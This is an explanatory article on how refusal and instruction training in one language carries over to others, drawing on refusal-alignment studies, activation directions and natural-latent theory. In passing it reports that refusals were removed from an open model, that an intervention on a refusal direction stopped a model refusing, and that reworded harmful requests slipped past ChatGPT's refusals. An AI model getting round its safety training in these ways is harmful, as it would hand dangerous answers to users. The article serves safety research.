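# Cross-lingual transfer of fine-tuning and safety training as evidence of shared concepts in language models

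## What does it mean for training to carry over from one language to another?

Cross-lingual transfer is the effect that training a language model in one language has on its behaviour in another. For example, Krasnodębska, Kusa and Lipani (2026), in *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models*, trained a model on 2,889 examples of refusing, all in English. The model was a copy of Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from Meta, that readily answered harmful requests because an outside developer had removed its refusals. After the training, when the model was asked harmful questions in Latvian from the same fourteen categories of harm, the share that drew a harmful answer fell from 54% to 6%.

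The fine-tuning data is in English, the source language, and the researchers test the effect in Latvian, the target language. Zero-shot cross-lingual transfer is a change of behaviour in a language that the fine-tuning data did not contain. "Zero-shot" refers only to this last round of training. The model had already processed Latvian text, and Meta had already tuned it to follow instructions and refuse, so the English examples may have partly restored behaviour it learned earlier. One interpretation of such results is that the model has a single internal variable, or latent, for "this request is harmful" that several languages share. The theory of natural latents tries to define this kind of variable exactly.

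### From pretraining to refusal

A language model first goes through pretraining, in which it learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) across a very large body of text. Much of that text comes from the web, where some languages are far more common than others. *Multi-lingual Functional Evaluation for Large Language Models* (2025) lists shares for an early 2025 release of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages: 43.37% English, 4.52% French, 0.20% Hindi and 0.0009% Yoruba. The archive therefore has about 48,000 times as much English as Yoruba. Even so, some models nominally cover many languages. Massoud and Ahmadi (2026), in *ABAQUS*, count 1,849 for the recent model Apertus, against 99 for XLM-R from 2020. They warn that such counts include every language in the training data, however little of it there was and however badly the model handles it.

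A pretrained model continues text. To make it answer requests, developers use supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model further on a much smaller set of requests and good answers. This shifts its weights (the numbers that training adjusts) towards producing similar answers. Preference tuning uses pairs of answers to the same request, one preferred and one rejected. The most common method in the studies of refusal is direct preference optimization (DPO). It raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one, compared with a frozen copy of the starting model, and needs no separate reward model to score answers.

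Refusal training applies either method to harmful requests. Each example in Krasnodębska and colleagues' dataset has a harmful question, a refusal as the preferred answer and a harmful reply as the rejected one, all in the same language. Models often hedge, so researchers need a rule for what counts as a refusal. *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (Aziz, Hanif and Koto, 2026) uses a strict rule that counts any reply with substantive content as an answer, even if it includes warnings.

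Developers depend on transfer because most of the training material is in English. Krasnodębska and colleagues cite a survey in which 113 of 144 safety datasets were exclusively English. *A Post-trainer's Guide to Multilingual Training Data* (2025) makes the same point about post-training in general. Where data in other languages is scarce, a multilingual model has to rely on transfer from English plus whatever other data is available.

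### Activations and directions

The evidence comes from inside the model as well as from its behaviour. As a model processes a prompt, it represents each token as a long list of numbers, called an activation. Each of the model's layers reads this list and adds its result to it. Researchers call the running total the residual stream. They usually record it at a chosen layer on one of the last tokens of the prompt, because by then the model has processed the whole request.

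If the list had only two numbers, every prompt would be a point on a sheet of graph paper. Suppose a few hundred harmful requests cluster around (4, 5) and a few hundred harmless ones around (1, 1). The arrow from the harmless centre to the harmful one runs 3 across and 4 up. Scaled to length 1, it is (0.6, 0.8), which is a direction in activation space. A prompt's score is how far along this direction it lies. The harmful centre scores 0.6 × 4 + 0.8 × 5 = 6.4, and the harmless centre scores 1.4. A new prompt at (3, 2) scores 3.4, slightly closer to the harmless centre's score.

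Real activations have thousands of numbers, but the arithmetic is the same. Aziz and colleagues write it as

v = (μ_H − μ_N) / ‖μ_H − μ_N‖, s(x) = h(x) · v

where μ_H and μ_N are the average activations of harmful and harmless prompts, h(x) is the activation of prompt x, and s(x) is its score. Nothing ties the arrow to one language. One can draw it from English prompts and then score Latvian ones, which may separate along it just as well, or hardly at all, or separate well but lie lower on the scale throughout.

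A harmfulness direction separates harmful requests from harmless ones, while a refusal direction causes the model to refuse. The two are easy to confuse because several studies compute both by this same subtraction, but the model may not use a direction that separates prompts correctly. To test whether a direction affects refusal, researchers weaken or strengthen the activations along it while the model runs and check whether refusals change. The model in the Latvian example stopped refusing after this kind of intervention.

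### The transfer ratio

A fall from 54% to 6% sounds large, but large compared with what? The natural yardstick is training in the target language itself. Let A be the source language and B the target. Let u0 be the unsafe response rate in B before training, meaning the share of harmful requests that the model answers, uA the rate in B after training in A, and uB the rate in B after training in B. The transfer ratio is

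R(A → B) = (u0 − uA) / (u0 − uB).

A value near 0 means that training in A barely changed the rate in B. A value near 1 means that it lowered the rate about as much as training in B would have, and a value above 1 means that it lowered the rate more. A negative value means that it raised the rate. These readings assume that training in B lowers the rate in B.

Krasnodębska and colleagues trained the 8B model separately in each of twelve European languages and tested every version in all twelve, so their results include all three rates for every pair of languages. Before training, the model gave harmful answers to 62.1% of the Slovak questions. Training in Slovak lowered this to 5.0%, and training in Czech, a closely related language, lowered it to 6.1%, so R is 0.98. Transfer from Latvian to Polish is weaker. The model gave harmful answers to 79.0% of the Polish questions before training,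 3.4% after training in Polish and 33.0% after training in Latvian, so R is 0.61.

Training in French did better on Slovak than training in Slovak did, with 1.9% unsafe answers and a ratio of 1.05. Models wrote the questions and answers for each language separately, and the Slovak examples may have been worse. Each language also had only one training run, and a second might have reversed the order. The result therefore doesn't show that training in French teaches the concept of harm better than training in Slovak does.

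When u0 is high, R makes transfer look better than it is. German training left 4.8% unsafe answers in Slovenian, three times the 1.6% left by Slovenian training, yet R is 0.94, so the rates should be reported alongside R. When u0 and uB are close together, R is mostly noise. The ordinary Llama 3.1 8B, with its refusals intact, gave harmful answers to about nine of 1,400 German questions, which leaves almost nothing for any training to improve. *How Well Does Mathematical Reasoning Transfer Across Languages in English-Centric LLMs?* (2025) reports a related problem with its index of relative gains, which became sensitive wherever the starting accuracy was low, although the main comparison held up under two other ratios.

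Older measures have a worse problem. The simplest is the score in the target language, and another is the transfer gap, the source-language score minus the target-language score. *Are Multilingual Models Actually Improving?* (2026) argues that source and target scores rise together as models improve, so a better target score need not mean better transfer. *Measuring Cross-Lingual Transferability of Multilingual Transformers on Sentence Classification* (2023) rejects the gap as well. The earlier measure closest to R is the "relative zero-shot ability" in *Revisiting the Primacy of English in Zero-shot Cross-lingual Transfer* (2021), which divides the target-language score after training in the source language by the score after training in the target language. It does not subtract the score before training, so a model that scores 60 before training, 60 after source training and 80 after target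 training would get 0.75 even though nothing has transferred. A ratio of gains would be 0.

### Which languages are low-resource?

Transfer often weakens in low-resource languages, those with little text in the training data. Developers seldom publish how much of each language they used, so researchers use proxies, commonly a language's share of Common Crawl. Aziz and colleagues call a language high-resource above 1%, medium-resource from 0.1% to 1% and low-resource below 0.1%. These shares are measured by automatic language detection. Thom Vaughan, an engineer at the Common Crawl Foundation, explains that since 2018 the archive has labelled its pages with a detector that can identify 160 languages, a small part of the world's total.

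The main alternative is a scale from 0 to 5 that Joshi, Santy and colleagues introduced in *The State and Fate of Linguistic Diversity and Inclusion* (2020). It combines the amount of unlabelled text, measured by Wikipedia pages, with the number of labelled datasets in two large catalogues. Class 5 has seven languages, including English, Spanish and Japanese. Class 0 has 2,191 languages, or 88% of those sorted, with practically no data of either kind. A language with plenty of web text but few labelled datasets will therefore rank higher by Common Crawl than by Joshi class, and some studies group languages by other criteria. For example, an appendix to *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (2026) has Bengali as medium-resource in its Common Crawl list and low-resource in a list taken from MultiJail, a set of harmful prompts in several languages.

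| Language | Tier by Common Crawl share | Joshi class | Tier in a safety dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polish | high | 4 | low (Krasnodębska and colleagues) |
| Indonesian | high | 3 | – |
| Korean | medium | 4 | medium (MultiJail) |
| Bengali | medium | 3 | low (MultiJail) |
| Swahili | low | 2 | low (MultiJail) |

The label "low-resource" has become very loose. *The Zeno's Paradox of 'Low-Resource' Languages* (2024) reviewed 150 papers that use the term and found little agreement on what it means. Massoud and Ahmadi found it applied to 1,073 languages, with anywhere from a few hundred speakers to over a billion. Their index scores languages from 0 to 100 by the corpora, models, tests, reference works and translated text available for them. In 96% of pairs of languages from different Joshi classes, the language in the higher class also scores higher. But the classes explain only 61% of the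 variation in scores, and scores within class 0 range from 0 to 60.

Studies of refusal put different languages in their low-resource groups, so one study's average for "low-resource languages" cannot stand in for another's. Krasnodębska and colleagues include Polish, Czech, Slovak, Slovenian, Lithuanian and Latvian. Aziz and colleagues include Swahili, Amharic, Burmese, Khmer, Sinhala and Yoruba, none of which are in the first group. *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?* (Ivanova, 2026) covers Bashkir and Tajik, which have even fewer resources and are both in class 1.

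### Who grades the answers?

Each version of a model produces 16,800 answers on the test by Krasnodębska and colleagues, far too many for people to read in twelve languages. Another model, called a judge, usually does the grading. Here, two moderation models labelled each answer as harmful or not, and GPT-4o-mini, a general-purpose model, made the decision when they disagreed.

LLM judges make mistakes, and those mistakes can be skewed in one direction. Aziz and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini as their only judge and had people check 600 of its verdicts in six low-resource languages. The annotators agreed with the judge on 92.5% of them. In 32 of the 45 disagreements, the judge labeled a reply a refusal and the annotator labeled it an answer, so the published refusal rates are probably somewhat too high. Even this check relied on machine translation, because the annotators read the replies beside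 an English version. Such checks are not routine. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) reviewed 33 papers on multilingual or low-resource work and found that most rely on one judge and tend to trust it too much. *Prompting Strategy Effects Depend on the Judge* (2026) concludes that researchers must validate both the judge and its instructions for each language.

Another method is to translate the answers into English and grade the translations. *When Do Language Models Endorse Limitations on Human Rights Principles?* (2026) compared this with grading the originals. The verdicts matched closely for languages with plenty of data. For Zulu, which had the least, the translated answers looked more extreme and more favourable to restricting rights than the originals. Translation can also change the meaning of the questions. Aziz and colleagues translated their prompts with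 Google Translate, then translated them back into English to measure how much meaning survived. The harmful prompts scored 96 out of 100 in Italian and 88 in Khmer, so when a model fails to refuse a prompt in Khmer, the reason may sometimes be that the translation obscured the question.

Studies also differ in whether they count every reply that is not a refusal or only harmful replies. Only the first count includes garbled or evasive replies. For the same model in Belarusian, Ivanova reports 24% by the first count and 16% by the second.

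Such errors affect the transfer ratio R less than the rates used to calculate it. Suppose a judge misses a fixed share m of the harmful answers in some language and wrongly flags a fixed share f of the safe ones. A true rate u is then measured as f + (1 − m − f)u. Because R is a ratio of differences between rates, f cancels in the subtractions and (1 − m − f) cancels in the division, so R is correct even though all three rates are wrong. This holds only if the judge errs equally often on every version of the model. English-only training at least partly broke that condition for the 8B model. The share of its answers in the language of the question dropped by nearly 40% for German, Czech, Slovak and Slovenian, so the judges were grading the English-trained and Slovak-trained models on text in partly different languages.

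## Why would carry-over suggest that a concept is shared?

OpenAI fine-tuned InstructGPT, an early instruction-following model, almost entirely on English, yet it also followed instructions in other languages. Jan Leike, an alignment researcher then at OpenAI, asked about this on Twitter. "We don't know why," he said in a podcast interview, AXRP's *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023). His tweet started a discussion on LessWrong, a forum where many alignment researchers write, and the answers there contain most of the argument for a shared concept and the main objections to it.

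One participant did not understand why anyone found the result puzzling. In their view, "follow instructions" is a natural abstraction, a category that almost any learner would form because of how the world is structured. A model trained on English instructions learns this general category, just as someone who learns to drive in a red car learns to drive cars of any colour. The participant could not think of another plausible way for the training to generalise.

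Leike had already seen the model sometimes write a summary in English when he asked for it in German. The rule "follow the instruction and answer in English" fits English-only training data as well as "follow the instruction and answer in its language", because no example separates the two. "Follow instructions if they are in English" fits too. The data alone therefore can't explain which rule the model picks up, so the explanation has to involve what the model had already learned.

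It is also unclear how much of a concept the training has to convey. In *Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning*, Hewitt and colleagues (2024) trained models on answers alone, without instructions, and the models still followed instructions. Training on a narrow domain such as poetry also worked, and the resulting models would write recipes on request. If so little training brings out the behaviour, pretraining may have taught it separately in each language. The poetry result also counts against a view held by InstructGPT's first author, Long Ouyang, who, according to Scale AI (2022), suspected that the generalisation came from the variety of uses in the fine-tuning data.

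### Is competence in the language enough?

Another answer on the forum was that InstructGPT's ability to follow German instructions needs no special explanation, because it could already read and write German. A critic replied that people can expect an effect without knowing its cause, as they expected lightning to start fires long before anyone knew how it did so.

The answer also implies that a model competent in two languages will carry what it learns in one over to the other. In *Beyond the Rosetta Stone*, Blum, Filippova and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind tested something close to this. They trained small models, typically with about 2 million parameters, from scratch on invented facts about when and where people were born and died. The facts came in two synthetic languages, and most appeared in only one of them. Every model recalled more than 99% of the facts in the language it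 had learned them in, but accuracy in the other language ranged from 40% to 100%. One model was perfect on both years and cities within a language, but it carried over every year and not every city.

Blum and colleagues found that models with higher cross-language accuracy represented a fact more similarly in both languages. They scored each model by dividing the similarity of a fact's representations across languages by their similarity within one language, and across training runs this score had a correlation of 0.97 with cross-language accuracy. Models represented the languages separately when the language was easy to identify and helped predict the answer, as it does when Spanish texts mention more Spanish cities.

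An experiment with two identical languages shows this more clearly. In *The Role of Language Imbalance in Cross-lingual Generalisation*, Schäfer, Ravfogel and colleagues (2024) cloned English by giving every token a second identity, which left grammar and meaning unchanged. They then wrote each training text in one version or the other. With a 50/50 split, the model reached a perplexity (a measure of prediction error, where lower is better) of 26.1 in each version. A model trained on half as much text, all in one version, reached 25.3, so the other half of the data had not helped. With a 90/10 split, the model did as well in the rarer version as a model trained on twice as much text in only that version. When they fine-tuned models in the common version, the skill also carried over better to the rare one.

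The difference showed up in the gradients, the directions in which an example pushes the model's weights. The average cosine similarity between the gradients of equivalent texts in the two versions (1 for the same direction, 0 for unrelated ones) was 0.07 after balanced training and 0.53 after unbalanced training. However, imbalance does not help in every case. Schäfer and colleagues found no sign that it brought the representations of real English and French closer together.

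These are small models, and neither study tested whether they could translate. Someone who thinks competence is enough could reply that InstructGPT could translate, and that this is the competence that matters. But that would explain carry-over by a connection between the languages instead of skill in each of them, which abandons the original claim. Leike's comparison with refusals also suggests that competence isn't enough. ChatGPT understood many reworded harmful requests well enough to answer them, but its training to refuse had not carried over to them.

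### Does tuning change language-neutral parts of the model?

In the same discussion, alignment researcher Quintin Pope suggested that reinforcement learning from human feedback, which OpenAI used for InstructGPT, would mostly change abstract circuits, which tend to be language-neutral. Language-specific circuits would continue to translate into and out of them. Pope said he was assuming that the abstract circuits are language-neutral, and another participant asked whether anyone had established that this training changes abstract circuits.

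The best test so far uses supervised fine-tuning. Bandarkar, Muller and colleagues (2024), in *Layer Swapping for Zero-Shot Cross-Lingual Transfer in Large Language Models*, trained Llama 3.1 8B on English maths problems. The first half of its 32 layers hardly changed. When they reset the first five layers and the last two to their original weights, the model kept its gains in maths. Training on general tasks in Swahili, Bengali, Telugu or Japanese instead made the largest changes close to the input and the output. They then combined the middle layers from the maths training with the outer layers from the language training. On a maths test in those four languages, the combined model beat the separately trained models and other ways of merging them by 10% on average.

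Pope's account predicts this, at least for maths. It doesn't show that refusal training or human feedback works the same way, and a middle layer isn't necessarily language-neutral. There is more direct evidence for grammar. *Causal Interventions Reveal Typologically Organized Syntactic Mechanisms in Multilingual Language Models* (2026) trained interventions on a model's activations in one language, for example on subject–verb agreement in English, and then applied them to the same construction in other languages. The interventions still worked, which suggests that the model uses some of the same mechanisms across these languages.

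Even if Pope is right, this moves the question back a step. Why would a model trained to predict text develop language-neutral circuits?

### What the theory of natural latents adds

One reply is "because the concept is natural." A participant in the discussion objected that this explains nothing until someone derives the result from the theory. The participant would not have been surprised by a connection or by the lack of one.

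The theory has become more exact since then. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, consider two observable things, X₁ and X₂, and a latent Λ. The latent is natural if it meets two conditions:

Mediation: P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) · P(X₂ | Λ)

Redundancy: Λ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂) for some functions f₁ and f₂

Mediation means that X₁ and X₂ are independent given Λ, so once Λ is known, X₁ gives no further information about X₂. Redundancy means that either X₁ or X₂ alone is enough to work out Λ. The theory's standard example is a gas in equilibrium. Two well-separated portions of the gas have the same temperature, so it can be worked out from either one. Given the temperature, the positions and speeds of the particles in one portion give no information about those in the other. Real cases meet these conditions only approximately. The theory allows a small remaining uncertainty for redundancy,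 H(Λ | Xᵢ) ≤ ε, and a similar error for mediation.

Their main theorem is about two agents who make the same predictions about X₁ and X₂ but explain them with different latents. If the first agent's latent is natural and the second agent's satisfies mediation, the second latent determines the first. This is because the natural latent can be determined from either X₁ or X₂ alone, so it is part of what they have in common. A latent that satisfies mediation accounts for everything they have in common, so it must contain the natural latent.

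To apply this to refusal, let X₁ be a request in English, X₂ the same request in Latvian, and Λ whether the request is harmful. Redundancy is plausible, since a reader of either language can judge whether the request is harmful. Mediation fails badly, because the two requests share more than Λ captures. For example, if the English request is about forging passports, the Latvian one is too. Transfer is evidence for something like redundancy inside one model, namely that the model arrives at the same variable from either language. It provides almost no evidence about mediation, because the test doesn't measure what else the two texts share.

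Redundancy does not guarantee transfer either. A model could store the harmfulness it infers from English text in one place and the harmfulness it infers from Latvian text in another. The two variables would always agree, so the condition would hold, but training that changed one could leave the other unchanged. The theorem does not rule this out, because it is about which latent determines which, not whether two languages use the same weights.

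Wentworth and Lorell offer a reason to expect sharing, but only as an intuition. They suggest that a system with a bottleneck between its inputs and its predictions will tend to use natural latents as intermediate steps, because these are the smallest summaries sufficient for the predictions. The experiment with cloned languages offers some support. With ten equally common clones, the model learned each as well as if it had seen 1.7 times as much text in that clone alone, compared with 0.89 times for two clones. Schäfer and colleagues suggest that a model with too little capacity for ten separate languages has to reuse its circuits. But the forum objection still applies, because getting from natural latents to transfer requires a further premise about how networks store what they learn.

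### A toy model of transfer

A linear model with three numbers is enough to show what that premise has to supply. Let each prompt produce an activation h. Its first number is the strength of the concept, say harmfulness. The second is active only for language A and the third only for language B. The model's tendency to refuse is w · h, where w is a list of three weights. A training step on a prompt in A adds ηg·h_A to the weights, where η is the step size and g the size of the error. The tendency to refuse then changes by

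ηg (h_A · h_A) for the prompt in A, and ηg (h_A · h_B) for a prompt in B.

If h_A = (1, 1, 0) and h_B = (0.8, 0, 1), text in B activates the concept almost as strongly as text in A. Since h_A · h_A = 2 and h_A · h_B = 0.8, B gets 0.4 of A's change without any training in B. If text in B activates the concept at only 0.1, B's share falls to 0.05. A training step in B would have changed B by 1.64 in the first case and 1.01 in the second, so the transfer ratio R is 0.8/1.64 = 0.49 in the first and 0.1/1.01 = 0.10 in the second.

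On this view, concepts can be shared to different degrees, and measured transfer also varies. *GRPO Beyond English* (2026) trained models in eleven languages with GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning. On French tasks, French training raised scores by 25.6 percentage points and Spanish training raised them by 24.6, a transfer ratio of 0.96. For Swahili and Telugu, training in other languages recovered less of the gain from training in the language itself.

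But carry-over can also occur without a shared concept. Suppose we add a fourth number for a surface cue that both languages share, such as a question mark or a brand name, so that h_A = (1, 1, 0, 1) and h_B = (0, 0, 1, 1). Text in B doesn't activate the concept, but B still gets a third of A's change, nearly as much as the 0.4 above.

Real languages share many such cues. English "computer" and Portuguese "computador" can both contain the token "comp". Blum and colleagues found that in four recent open models, overlap between the vocabularies of English and other languages had an average correlation of 0.69 with how consistently the models answered factual questions. But the shared tokens may not transfer the answers directly. The researchers also trained small models on names, cities and years spelled the same way in both languages, and many still failed to transfer facts. The researchers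 argue that overlap helps indirectly, by making the languages harder to tell apart early in training so that the model builds one representation for both.

Adding harmless prompts to the training data can cancel a cue in the toy model. Suppose the training also includes a harmless prompt in A, (0, 1, 0, 1), and lowers the model's tendency to refuse it with a step of equal size. Together, the two steps change the weights in proportion to (1, 1, 0, 1) − (0, 1, 0, 1) = (1, 0, 0, 0), so only the concept's weight changes. B then gets 0.8 of A's change if it activates the concept at 0.8, and none if it doesn't activate the concept. The refusal training behind the Latvian result used only harmful questions, so it would not have cancelled such a cue.

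How far can one trust a linear model here? *Discern Truth from Falsehood* sets out the general case, following earlier work by Ren and Sutherland. For the first token of an answer, *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) gives the effect on prompt x′ of one training step on prompt x as approximately

Δ log π(y | x′) ≈ −η 𝒜(x′) 𝒦(x′, x) 𝒢(x, y)

The factor 𝒢 is the error on the trained example, and 𝒜 converts changes in the model's raw scores into changes in log-probability. Transfer depends on 𝒦, the product of the two prompts' gradients. In the toy model the gradient is the activation, so 𝒦 becomes h_A · h_B.

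We could infer little from one step if 𝒦 changed a lot during training. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) found it relatively stable in an experiment with handwritten digits. For language models, *Mining Useful General Data for Low-Resource Domain Adaptation* (2025) reports that its size changes during fine-tuning but its direction hardly does. If that holds across languages, pretraining largely determines how much refusal training will transfer. In the small models of Blum and colleagues, the similarity of gradients across languages had a correlation of 0.94 with accuracy in the other language, which also fits this explanation.

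Similar activations are a weaker sign than similar gradients. *When English Isn't the Best Teacher* (2026) found that the similarity between a model's representations of a sentence and its translation predicts transfer much better than the linguistic similarity of the two languages does. But it studied examples in the prompt, which don't change the model's weights. *Why Better Cross-Lingual Alignment Fails for Better Cross-Lingual Transfer* (2026) studied encoders, older models that analyse text without generating it. Training them to represent two languages alike often pushed the weights in a direction almost unrelated to the one the task needed, and sometimes in an opposing one. So a model's representations of two languages can become more alike in ways that the trained behaviour doesn't use.

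### Recognition, link and expression

A trained behaviour can reach a new language through a shared concept only if text in that language activates the latent (recognition), the latent drives the behaviour (link), and the model produces the behaviour in that language (expression).

In the toy model, recognition is the first number in h_B, and a fall from 0.8 to 0.1 is a failure of recognition. The link is the weight that training puts on the concept, and it can stay weak even when recognition is good. Suppose English prompts also contain strong English-only signs of harm, so that h_A = (1, 3, 0). The training step then mostly changes the English-only weight, and a prompt in B that activates the concept at 0.8 gets only 8% of the change that A gets. Training stops once the English answers are right, and by then the output for B has barely changed.

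The toy model has no counterpart to expression, but expression failed with Leike's German request. The model recognised the request but wrote the summary in English. How much this matters depends on the behaviour. An English summary is of little use to someone who reads only German, but an English refusal of a harmful German question still withholds the harmful answer. Layer swapping probably helps with both recognition and expression. Scores in the other languages rose even though the layers with the maths training stayed the same, so part of the earlier shortfall must have come from reading the questions or writing the answers.

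Because transfer through the concept needs all three steps, a success and a failure are not equally informative. If each step works 80% of the time, given that the earlier ones did, all three work only 51% of the time. Let H be the claim that text in the target language activates the same latent as text in the source language. Let s be the probability of transfer if H is true, and q the probability of transfer if H is false, for example through a surface cue. The likelihood ratios, by which one multiplies the odds on H, are

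s / q after a success, and (1 − s) / (1 − q) after a failure.

If H is true, recognition has already happened, and only the link and expression can fail. If each has an 80% chance of succeeding, s is 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64. The 80% figure and the other values below are invented to show how the ratios behave.

| Situation | s | q | Odds on H after success | Odds on H after failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
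| Link and expression usually work, cues possible | 0.64 | 0.20 | × 3.2 | × 0.45 |
| Link and expression each work half the time | 0.25 | 0.20 | × 1.25 | × 0.94 |
| Link and expression usually work, cues mostly excluded | 0.64 | 0.02 | × 32 | × 0.37 |

With the figures in the first row, the probability of H rises from 50% to 76% after a success and falls to 31% after a failure. The second row is closer to what one might expect in a low-resource language, where the model writes poorly and the link may be weak. With those figures, a failure lowers the probability only to 48%. A success is also weak evidence, because the cue is almost as likely as the concept to have produced it.

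Excluding cues makes successful carry-over ten times as strong as evidence of a shared concept, but it hardly changes the strength of a failure as evidence. A failure is informative only when researchers test the steps separately. They can test recognition with harmfulness scores, the link by intervening on the latent, and expression by reading the answers.

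## How far does instruction tuning in English carry over?

Researchers first studied this kind of transfer in classifiers. In 2018 Google released multilingual BERT, an encoder pretrained on text in 104 languages. After fine-tuning on a task in one language, the model could often do the same task in others. In *Beto, Bentz, Becas*, Wu and Dredze (2019) tested this on five tasks, including document classification and part-of-speech tagging, across 39 languages. The model was competitive with the best published methods on every task. In *How multilingual is Multilingual BERT?*, Pires, Schlinger and Garrette (2019) found that transfer worked even between languages with different scripts, so shared spelling can't be the whole explanation. Transfer worked best between languages with similar structures, and it was poor for some pairs.

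XLM-R followed in 2020 and behaved similarly. Gaschi, Cerda and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring the Relationship between Alignment and Cross-lingual Transfer in Multilingual Transformers*, fine-tuned four models of this kind in English and tested them in Arabic, Spanish, French, Russian and Chinese. They also measured how often a word's activation was closer to its translation's activation than to any other word's. Transfer was better when this happened more often, with rank correlations between 0.70 and 0.92 depending on the task and the layer.

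A classifier outputs a label such as "noun", which is the same for every language. For its training to transfer, it has to recognize nouns in the target language and link them to that label, but it doesn't have to write in the language. A model that follows instructions also has to write an answer in the target language.

### What InstructGPT showed

Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) report in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* that over 96% of InstructGPT's tuning data was in English. In the full version of the paper, they estimate that the true share may be 99% or higher, because the automatic language detector made mistakes. The dataset had about 110,000 prompts, so about 4,400 were in other languages if the English share was 96%, and about 1,100 if it was 99%. These prompts covered at least 20 languages, including French and German, so neither OpenAI's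 published French example nor Leike's German one was strictly zero-shot.

The French prompt is a request for a short story in French about a frog that travels back in time to ancient Greece. GPT-3, the model before tuning, wrote more story prompts, while InstructGPT wrote the story. The researchers picked this prompt to illustrate the behaviour. Because the request specifies French, it doesn't test whether InstructGPT replies in the user's language by default. The researchers didn't measure how often it does, but they noticed that it often answered non-English prompts in English. The example shows that the habit of following a request instead of continuing the text can carry over to French, but not how reliably it does.

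### Tuning on English alone

Chirkova and Nikoulina (2024), in *Zero-shot cross-lingual transfer in instruction tuning of large language models*, measured how well English instruction tuning carries over to other languages. They tuned Llama 2 13B, which was pretrained mostly on English, on 15,000 English instructions with answers. Fluent speakers then rated its replies to 30 requests in English, French, Portuguese and Russian. The researchers repeated the test after tuning on only 1,000 English examples, and after adding machine translations of the larger dataset into the other three languages.

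| Average rating (0 to 2) | English prompts, 15,000 English examples | Other languages, same model | Other languages, 1,000 English examples | Other languages, with translated examples added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 1.77 | 1.35 | 0.94 | 1.09 |
| Correct language | 2.00 | 1.87 | 1.27 | 1.96 |
| Fluency | 2.00 | 1.81 | 1.25 | 1.82 |
| Factual accuracy | 1.80 | 1.46 | 1.16 | 1.24 |

The English-only model was clearly less helpful in the other languages than in English. Adding examples in those languages made it even less helpful and improved only its choice of language. The translations may have been poor, and 30 requests is a small sample, but GPT-3.5 also rated the English-only model more helpful on a larger set of 113 requests. Training in the other languages did not close the gap with English, so the gap doesn't look like a failure of transfer.

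Transfer depended on the number of training examples and the learning rate, or step size. A model trained on a thousand examples answered well in English, but when prompted in other languages it often replied incoherently or in English. At the lowest of three learning rates, the model's replies were less relevant in some languages, and at the highest it slipped into English. Chirkova and Nikoulina chose the rate by testing the model in all four languages, so they used some information from the target languages, though no training examples.

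Kew, Schottmann and Sennrich (2023), in *Turning English-centric LLMs Into Polyglots*, concluded that tuning on English alone was not enough. They tuned Llama 2 7B on 3,200 English conversations, then replaced 200 at a time with conversations in Spanish, Russian, German, Chinese and French. GPT-3.5 rated the answers for helpfulness. The first added language substantially raised ratings in languages with a fair amount of pretraining text, including ones absent from the tuning data. Ratings levelled off at three languages. Conversations translated from English worked as well as ones originally written in the added languages, which suggests that the gain didn't come from more varied requests.

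The two studies' results conflict less than they seem to. Kew and colleagues gave the lowest rating to any answer in the wrong language, so much of the gain they measured may come from models answering in the right language more often. They also trained for a long time on a small dataset, with 2,000 steps of 64 sequences each, or 40 sequences for every conversation in the dataset. Chirkova and Nikoulina's results suggest that a small dataset makes a model overfit to English.

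Kew and colleagues also tested multiple-choice questions and natural language inference, in which the model decides whether one sentence follows from another. Tuning on more languages made little difference to either. Neither task requires the model to write in the target language, so this fits the idea that the extra languages mainly help with expression. On the inference test, though, instruction tuning didn't measurably help in any language, so there was no gain to transfer.

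### Why would 40 examples help?

Shaham, Herzig and colleagues (2024), in *Multilingual Instruction Tuning With Just a Pinch of Multilinguality*, started with PaLM 2-S, a Google model pretrained on hundreds of languages. They translated about 4,600 English instructions and answers into 11 languages and tuned a separate model in each of the twelve languages, including English. A larger PaLM 2 model compared each model's answers with those of the model tuned in the language being tested, and a score of 50 means equal quality. Even the model tuned in Hindi, which had the lowest average, scored over 30 in 9 of the 11 other languages. The scores don't subtract what the model could do before tuning, so they are not transfer ratios.

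Replacing 40 of the English examples with examples in the 11 other languages, fewer than four per language on average, substantially improved answers in those languages. Adding only five languages also improved answers in six that the tuning data did not contain.

Forty examples can't teach a model Estonian. They also couldn't have helped much with the choice of language, because Shaham and colleagues found that their models consistently replied in the user's language, whichever language they had been tuned in. Examples in several languages may instead make the trained behavior depend less on signs of English, though the researchers did not test this. InstructGPT may have been tuned on around a thousand non-English examples, which could explain much of its success in other languages.

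### What carries over and what does not?

| Part of the behaviour | Does it carry over from English? | Step involved |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding the request | Mostly, if the model had enough pretraining text in the language | Recognition |
| Giving a helpful answer instead of continuing the text | Yes, with enough data and suitable settings | Link |
| Replying in the user's language | Depends on pretraining and tuning | Expression |
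| Getting the facts right | Less well, and tuning in the target language doesn't help | Recognition of the fact, which is a different latent |

Chirkova and Nikoulina tested understanding by adding conditions to the requests, such as a format, a style or a second question. The English-tuned model met them 65% of the time in Russian and 62% in English. A model can still misunderstand individual words. *From Specialization to Generalization* (2026) found that English-only tuning for hate-speech tasks improved performance in other languages, but the model did poorly on slurs, which are specific to each language.

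Factual accuracy carries over less well than instruction following. Chirkova and Nikoulina's model explained the rules of games popular in the United States well in English, but often made things up in other languages. Neither translated examples nor a base model with more multilingual pretraining improved its accuracy. The model still responded to the request with a fluent explanation, so instruction following did carry over. The prompt failed to elicit the relevant knowledge, which a model may hold in one language and not another. Poor accuracy is therefore weak evidence against a shared concept of following instructions.

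The steps are harder to separate in low-resource languages. Kew and colleagues used this label for Greek, Hindi and Icelandic, which Meta does not list in Llama 2's pretraining data. Even after multilingual tuning, the model's answers were in the right language but mostly nonsense. The model failed at least to express an answer, and we can't tell from nonsense whether it understood the request.

### Answering in the wrong language

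Models also answer in the wrong language after other kinds of training, an error researchers call language confusion. *OLA* (2026) summarises work by Marchisio and colleagues, who found that models sometimes did not respond in Hindi even when explicitly instructed to. The error can affect a whole answer, a sentence or a single word.

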